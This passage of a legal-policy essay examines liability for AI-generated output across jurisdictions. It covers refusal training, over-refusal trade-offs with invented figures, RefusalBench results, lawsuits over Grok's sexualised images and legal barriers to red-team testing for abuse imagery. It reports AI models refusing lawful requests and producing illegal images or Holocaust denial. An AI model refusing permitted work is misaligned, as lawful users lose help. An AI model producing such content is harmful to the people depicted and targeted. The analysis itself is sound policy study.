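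The exemption does not fit image generation. The user provides a prompt, and perhaps a photo, and the operator's system generates the rest. The Act's preamble says that the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself, or cases where the provider's active role gives it knowledge of or control over the content. An operator could argue that its system only processes the user's information automatically, as a file converter does. That argument is plausible when the system crops a photo, but much less plausible when it generates a body.

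In civil orders, German courts have so far treated AI output as the operator's own content. The Hamburg court that ruled on Grok's post about Campact treated the claim as xAI's own. A regional court in Munich did the same with Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reported on 1 July 2026 that the Munich court had issued a temporary injunction and classed Google as a direct infringer.

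It is harder to decide whether the exemption covers storage after generation. Suppose a user generates an image and then saves it in an online gallery that the same company runs. If he had saved it to another company's server, that company would clearly be a host. It would be strange to deny the exemption merely because one company runs both services, since by saving the image he has provided it for storage. But the operator could then use the gallery to pass off its own content as a customer's. The sensible solution is to treat the two acts separately, so that the exemption can cover storing the image until the operator learns what it is, but not generating it.

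That solution does not help an operator that saves every output automatically, because the exemption covers only storage at the user's request. It also does not help when a bot posts its own reply in public, since no user chose to post it. Lawfare notes that when people ask Grok whether a post is true, one service may be both distributing a user's claim and adding its own answer. X is a host for the post but probably not for the answer.

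### Operators' duties in Britain and China

Britain kept a similar exemption after leaving the EU, in regulations from 2002 that expressly cover criminal penalties for storage. Parliament has also written versions of it into newer offences. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives no immunity and requires services to reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content and to remove it quickly once they know of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

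Most of these duties concern content that one user can pass to another. If a user generates content with an automated tool, the Act treats it as the user's. The Act can also treat a bot as a user, unless the service's provider controls it. Someone who posts a picture made with an image generator is therefore posting user content, while a reply from a platform's own chatbot is harder to classify. A private chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share anything falls largely outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to close that gap.

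The Act also deals with the problem that a bot has no state of mind. A service judging whether content amounts to an offence must normally consider what the person behind it intended. If the content came from a bot, the service considers the intent of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. A regulator can rely on that assumption when deciding whether a post should come down, but a criminal court could not convict on it.

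China gives operators no comparable immunity for generated content. Under the interim measures that the Shanghai court cited in the Alien Chat case, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law with the service, it must warn them, restrict their account or end their access, keep the records and report the user.

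A breach of these duties is not automatically a crime. But under a 2015 change to Chinese law, a network service provider commits an offence if it ignores a regulator's order to correct its security failings and serious consequences follow, such as illegal information spreading widely. A company's managers can be punished too.

### Immunity in the three cases

The table shows what protection the operator would have if a prosecutor brought charges over the output. The user's position differs because he is responsible for his own request.

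| | United States | Germany and France | England and Wales | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A photo editor returns a nude that the user did not ask for | Federal charge: no immunity. State charge: probably none, because the editor added the nudity | None for generating it. Possibly the hosting exemption for a copy the user chose to save, until the operator knows about it | Much the same as in the EU | None |
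| **B.** A chatbot denies the Holocaust in a public thread | No offence, and the First Amendment might defeat a new one | Probably none, because the operator's bot wrote and posted the reply | No offence of denial. Probably no hosting exemption if the reply broke another law | None |
| **C.** A chatbot accurately answers a future gunman's questions | Federal charge: no immunity under Section 230. State charge: doubtful, but stronger if the chatbot only repeated web pages. The First Amendment may protect factual answers | Probably none for the answers, though they were lawful in themselves | Much the same as in the EU | None, and the operator must act if it discovers the user's plan |

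## What liability rules reward when labs train refusals

A company that trains a model to refuse illegal requests must also decide how many lawful requests the model will refuse. Legislators did not have this decision in mind when they wrote the laws on making, possession, complicity and immunity, but those laws still make some choices legally riskier than others.

### How a model learns to refuse

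Developers usually teach refusal in two stages after the model has learned to produce text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grading program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to refuse harmful requests. The company showed a model the written safety policy along with each request, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and threw out examples that a second model judged unsafe. It then trained on the remaining examples without the policy text, so the model would learn to apply the policy unprompted. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused.

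That works well when the prompt makes the user's purpose plain. But people with different purposes often type the same words, and the model has only those words to go on. In an example from the OpenAI team, o3 received two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, though the same information would have answered both.

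A developer can train a model to refuse more readily, but it will then also refuse more people who meant no harm. In case A, a model that always refuses to make a photo "more glamorous" will turn away everyone who wanted better lighting, while one that always complies will sometimes produce an image of the person undressed.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider receives 10 million borderline prompts a month and 0.1 per cent come from people who want illegal content. That makes 10,000 illegal requests and 9,990,000 lawful ones. The provider can train its model under either of two policies.

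| | Policy 1 (lenient) | Policy 2 (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal requests stopped | 90% | 99% |
| Illegal outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lawful requests refused | 2% | 10% |
| Number of lawful refusals | 199,800 | 999,000 |

The strict policy prevents 900 more illegal outputs, but the model also refuses 799,200 more lawful requests, or 888 for each additional illegal output prevented. About 99% of the requests refused under this policy are lawful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the content. Most people would accept 888 refused photo edits to prevent one sexual image of a child, but perhaps not to prevent one unlawful insult.

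A company will also count its own costs. If each illegal output costs it *F* and each lawful refusal costs it *c*, the strict policy is cheaper when

900 × *F* > 799,200 × *c*, or *F* > 888 × *c*

The law can raise *F* through fines, but it has little effect on *c*. A user whose lawful question goes unanswered normally has no claim against the company, so *c* is mostly the company's lost business, and the user bears the rest of the loss.

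### Four liability rules

The table shows what each rule rewards if the company cares only about its own costs.

| Who is liable for an illegal output | What the rule rewards | Effect on publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Refusing as little as customers and reputation allow | None |
| Also the provider, if it knew about the output | Not reading the logs | Encourages it, because the developer then sees no outputs |
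| Also the provider, if its safeguards were below the state of the art | Matching competitors and stopping there | Discourages it, because a host can keep its safeguards up to date |
| Also the provider, in every case | Refusing anything doubtful, or withdrawing the feature | Depends on whether a developer that runs nothing counts as a provider |

If only the user is liable, the law sets *F* at zero. The company would choose the lenient policy, and might skip refusal training altogether if the results did not bring bad publicity and penalties from advertisers and app stores.

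If the provider is liable only for outputs it knew about, the two policies are equally safe for it as long as nobody reviews the outputs. The managers can work out that the lenient policy will let through about 1,000 illegal outputs, but such statistical knowledge rarely counts as knowledge of any one of them. If the company hires reviewers who find half of the illegal outputs, the lenient policy leaves it with 500 files a month to delete and perhaps report, and it risks liability if it acts too slowly. The strict policy leaves it with only 50. A knowledge rule therefore rewards better refusals only in companies that pay for review.

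German law works similarly. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that a provider that hosts its model may learn about misuse and can then be obliged to report offenders or restrict their access, but they still recommend monitoring.

In the United States, the doctrine of wilful blindness reduces the legal advantage of not knowing about harmful output, and duties that begin with a complaint reduce it elsewhere. According to Kingsley Napley, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if someone reports that it was shared without consent. But if a user generates a fake nude and keeps it in a private gallery, the person it shows will probably never find out and report it.

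Under a state-of-the-art rule, a provider that meets the standard pays nothing for the illegal outputs that remain. If courts accept a lenient refusal policy as good enough, a company does not reduce its liability by adopting a stricter one. Companies would also have good reason to buy the same filters, which would leave them with the same gaps.

Civil courts have sometimes refused to let an industry set its own standard. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

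Requiring the best available safeguards, as the German lawyers do, avoids that problem, but a company cannot be sure what a court will later regard as the best. Being too strict is therefore safer, since no prosecutor will charge the company for refusing to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, favours liability for negligence, arguing in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* that it encourages safer design and stronger testing, as it has for cars, toys and medicines. The group supports the AI LEAD Act, a bill before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The comparison with cars leaves out over-refusal. Unlike better brakes on a car, stricter filters on a model often stop it from doing what a lawful user needs.

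If the provider is liable in every case, the outcome depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a lawful refusal costs the company five cents in lost business. The company will choose the strict policy once the fine exceeds $44.40 per illegal output. If each refusal also wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, a $100 fine would lead the company to impose $888 of losses on its users to prevent one illegal output. That makes sense for CSAM, where the harm is far greater than $100, but not for every kind of illegal content.

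The company could also refuse all 10 million prompts. This would prevent the last 100 illegal outputs that the strict policy allows, but it would also refuse 8,991,000 more lawful prompts, or 89,910 for each illegal output prevented. The risk of a fine would rarely justify that, but a manager who might go to prison over a single output would probably withdraw the feature. Florida's proposed penalties for companies whose AI systems participate in a crime would come close to that kind of liability if the eventual bill required no guilty mind.

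One advantage of liability in every case is that it always rewards a company for finding a way to stop more illegal outputs without refusing more lawful requests. The other rules do so only in some circumstances, such as when the company reads its logs or has fallen behind its competitors.

A developer's decision to publish a model's weights depends on who counts as the provider. If liability falls only on whoever runs the model, the developer can publish the weights and leave the risk to others. If it also falls on the developer, the developer is liable for copies it cannot recall, and few careful companies would publish a capable image model. Neither rule accounts for the benefits of publication, such as letting outside researchers examine the model.

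English tool offences put little pressure on developers of general-purpose models. The government promised in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence covering CSAM generators "will not criminalise AI developers".

### OpenAI's move away from hard refusals

The example assumes that a model can only comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI dropped that assumption when it trained GPT-5 in 2025. Under the new method, called safe completion, the model can also give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. The reward for each answer is

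*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores low on helpfulness, so it might earn 0.1. A general overview with a suggestion of where to get proper advice might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows.

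OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completions and the other on refusals. It asked outside reviewers to judge the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent.

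In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risk, OpenAI's grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 is also more capable, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. In the controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illicit behaviour, although the team thinks the extra failures were probably less serious.

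The results suggest that the figure of 888 refusals is not fixed. Better training can reduce both kinds of error. In case A, for example, an image editor could return a well-lit photo with the clothes unchanged.

The paper attributes the change to the brittleness of refusals and the wish to be more helpful. The test in OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour is now whether an answer would give "meaningful facilitation" to wrongdoing. That wording sounds like the law of assistance, but the similarity is not evidence that lawyers prompted the change.

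Judging the output works for offences that concern content, but is less useful in case C, where a chatbot gives a future gunman accurate answers that are harmless in themselves. OpenAI partly covers this by telling its models to refuse when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the models could give the same information to someone else. The campus gunman's early questions would not have triggered that rule.

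*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. It proposes a way to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How often models refuse now

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computer-based protein design. The requests came in sets of three that posed the same kind of task with proteins of increasing biological risk. The team sent each request to each model five times. The models' refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

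The study found no significant relationship between how often models refused and their provider's jurisdiction, and the American models split into a group that refused often and a group that refused rarely. This suggests that national law does not determine how often models refuse, but the evidence is thin because there was only one European model. Protein design is also mostly lawful, so the study provides little evidence about CSAM, where all the main providers have strong legal reasons to refuse.

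The model's provider mattered much more. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which the team takes as a sign that they came from the company's service rather than from each model's own reasoning. An outside tester trying to measure refusal training may therefore be measuring a filter instead.

Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at distinguishing risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Three models failed to refuse even a set of 15 prompts the team had written as clear cases for refusal.

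The team measured discrimination with Youden's J, a standard statistic that subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct alarms. In the invented example, the lenient policy scores 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 and the strict one 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The strict policy scores slightly better because J gives the two error rates equal weight and does not account for lawful requests outnumbering illegal ones by 999 to 1. A regulator who set a minimum J could reward hundreds of thousands of extra refusals without noticing.

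Weidener and colleagues also report that providers now compete openly on low rates of over-refusal. This competition raises *c*, so it may restrain companies that would otherwise refuse too much.

### Law in the rules that companies write for their models

Some companies mention the law in the rules they publish for their models. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable laws. As an example, it contrasted someone who asks for shoplifting tips with a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but also treats unnecessary refusals as a real drawback.

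These documents show that both companies want their models to consider the law, but not how much weight the law carries in training or whether anyone had a particular offence in mind.

### The Virginia and Oregon suits over Grok

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies, including X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), over Grok's sexualised images. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that both states rely on consumer-protection law. These are civil cases at their earliest stage, and no court has tested the allegations.

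Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company removed "industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals, and that it advertised a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. He says "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and argues that most major developers had designed their products so that they could not produce sexualised images.

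His evidence includes the company's published system prompt, in which, according to the lawsuit, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily refer to a minor. Every provider has to assume good intent to some extent, since most borderline prompts are lawful. That assumption is much harder to defend where a mistake could produce a sexual image of a child.

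The wording of a published prompt and the company's decision in January to limit image generation to paying users are easy to verify. Jones's claim that the company weakened the safeguards in order to grow is a plausible inference about motive, but both suits draw heavily on news reports, and internal messages could support or undermine it.

SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. The states are in effect asking for liability when a company's protections fall below the industry standard, while the company blames the users.

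Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number to be proved at trial. If a court counted every illegal image as a violation, the lenient policy in the invented example would cost $2.5 million a month and the strict one $250,000. The strict policy would then be cheaper for any company that loses less than about $2.82 on each lawful request it refuses. But the court may count violations differently, because Virginia's main claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. That theory rewards companies that describe their safeguards accurately, but also those that promise nothing.

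### The prosecutors' letter on gun violence

On 3 December 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. The 21 prosecutors who signed included the district attorneys of all five New York City boroughs. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked for five safeguards.

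The most direct request is that chatbots stop giving information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to buy a gun without a background check. Another is a "crisis protocol" for users who express interest in firearms and show violent or suicidal intent. The protocol would stay in place even if the user rephrased or called the conversation role play. Companies are also asked to have people review high-risk conversations, to refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them.

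Under the crisis protocol, a model would refuse fewer lawful users than under a ban on weapons questions, because the protocol applies only when the user also shows a sign of violent or suicidal intent. Hunters would rarely trigger it, but a novelist might, and could not then explain that the murderer is fictional.

The letter has no legal force, and it conflicts with the incentives a knowledge rule creates. In case C, a provider that followed the letter might have an employee who had read the gunman's conversation, while a provider that ignored it would have nobody. The careful provider would be easier to prosecute if its reviewer made the wrong decision. A legislature could avoid this by protecting reviewers who act in good faith, or by requiring every provider to review.

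In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her account months earlier but did not tell the police, because its human reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then its threshold for doing so. She had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI has since told Canadian lawmakers that under its new protocols it would have referred her first account to the police.

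The change of threshold is documented, but the reason is not. Fear of liability, public criticism and the deaths themselves could each explain it. Like over-refusal, a lower threshold affects people who were never going to hurt anyone. The company will report more of them, and a visit from the police is worse than an unanswered question.

### Why testing a refusal can be a crime

A provider can find out how well its model refuses only by sending it forbidden requests. This is legally safe for most subjects, but with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), each test that finds a weakness may also create an illegal image.

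The number of tests required makes the problem worse. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails on fewer than one forbidden prompt in 100, a tester needs 299 prompts in a row without a failure. Over 299 prompts, a model with the strict policy's 1 per cent failure rate would produce about three illegal images, and one with the lenient policy's 10 per cent rate would produce about 30.

US federal law does not exempt companies or researchers who test whether AI models will generate child sexual abuse material, according to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A tester could quickly exceed the limit of the § 1466A defence, which covers fewer than three images. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing, but testers there could still face federal charges.

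Developers cannot rely only on removing the relevant pictures from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results, a model could still produce a concept in combination with others after its developers had filtered out about 94 per cent of the pictures of that concept.

Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, depends on partners that are legally allowed to handle CSAM. When a model does not perform as expected, Thorn's engineers must wait for feedback from those partners. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, said they would do more testing themselves if the law were clearer. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not describe how.

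Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed a legal safe harbour for this testing. In a January 2026 New York Times opinion article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users and "frightens companies" away from testing. Companies may fear prosecution more than they need to, because a prosecutor would have little to gain from charging a company that was trying to fix its own filter. But few corporate lawyers would advise a client to commit what looks like a serious offence and rely on a prosecutor's good sense.

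Pfefferkorn prefers a short, narrow federal statute. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers under the computer-hacking law. A later administration could withdraw such a letter, or an executive order to the same effect. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but these would not work for a whole industry.

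The main objection to protecting safety testers is that offenders might pose as them. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors. This seems sensible, but it would exclude independent researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Some companies block such research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. A developer can promise not to do either, but it cannot exempt anyone from criminal law.

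A safe harbour also faces a political obstacle. Pfefferkorn says some people in Congress see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

### Authorised testing in Britain

Britain has legislated on the problem but has not yet solved it. In its November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, most had relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the government's AI Security Institute in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

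Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create defences for people they authorise to test technology. The testing covers whether a model was made or adapted to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used to do so. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and a tester who breaks the conditions may face a fine. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. AISI expects the number of testers to be small.

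The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations, which they did not appear to have done by early December. Until they do, a British tester who generates an illegal image is in much the same legal position as before.

The defence can apply to offences that include requesting a fake intimate image of an adult under section 66F and sending an obscene message over a public network. This is some evidence that Parliament thought a prompt to a model might itself be an offence, although drafters often list offences just to be safe. The rest of the English list covers only sexual and obscene material, so someone who tests whether a chatbot will provide information useful to terrorists would have to rely on the reasonable excuse defence in the terrorism offence itself.

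Section 111 permits testing but does not require it. A company that never tests avoids both the legal risk and a written record of its model's failures, which a prosecutor could later use to prove what the company knew. Campaigners told the BBC in November 2025 that the government needed to do more (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

Ministers could go further under another power in the same Act, which allows them to regulate AI services to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that they must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. A duty to test would remove the advantage of not knowing, at least for companies that host their models. AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly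 of open-weight models, which people can retrain after testing.
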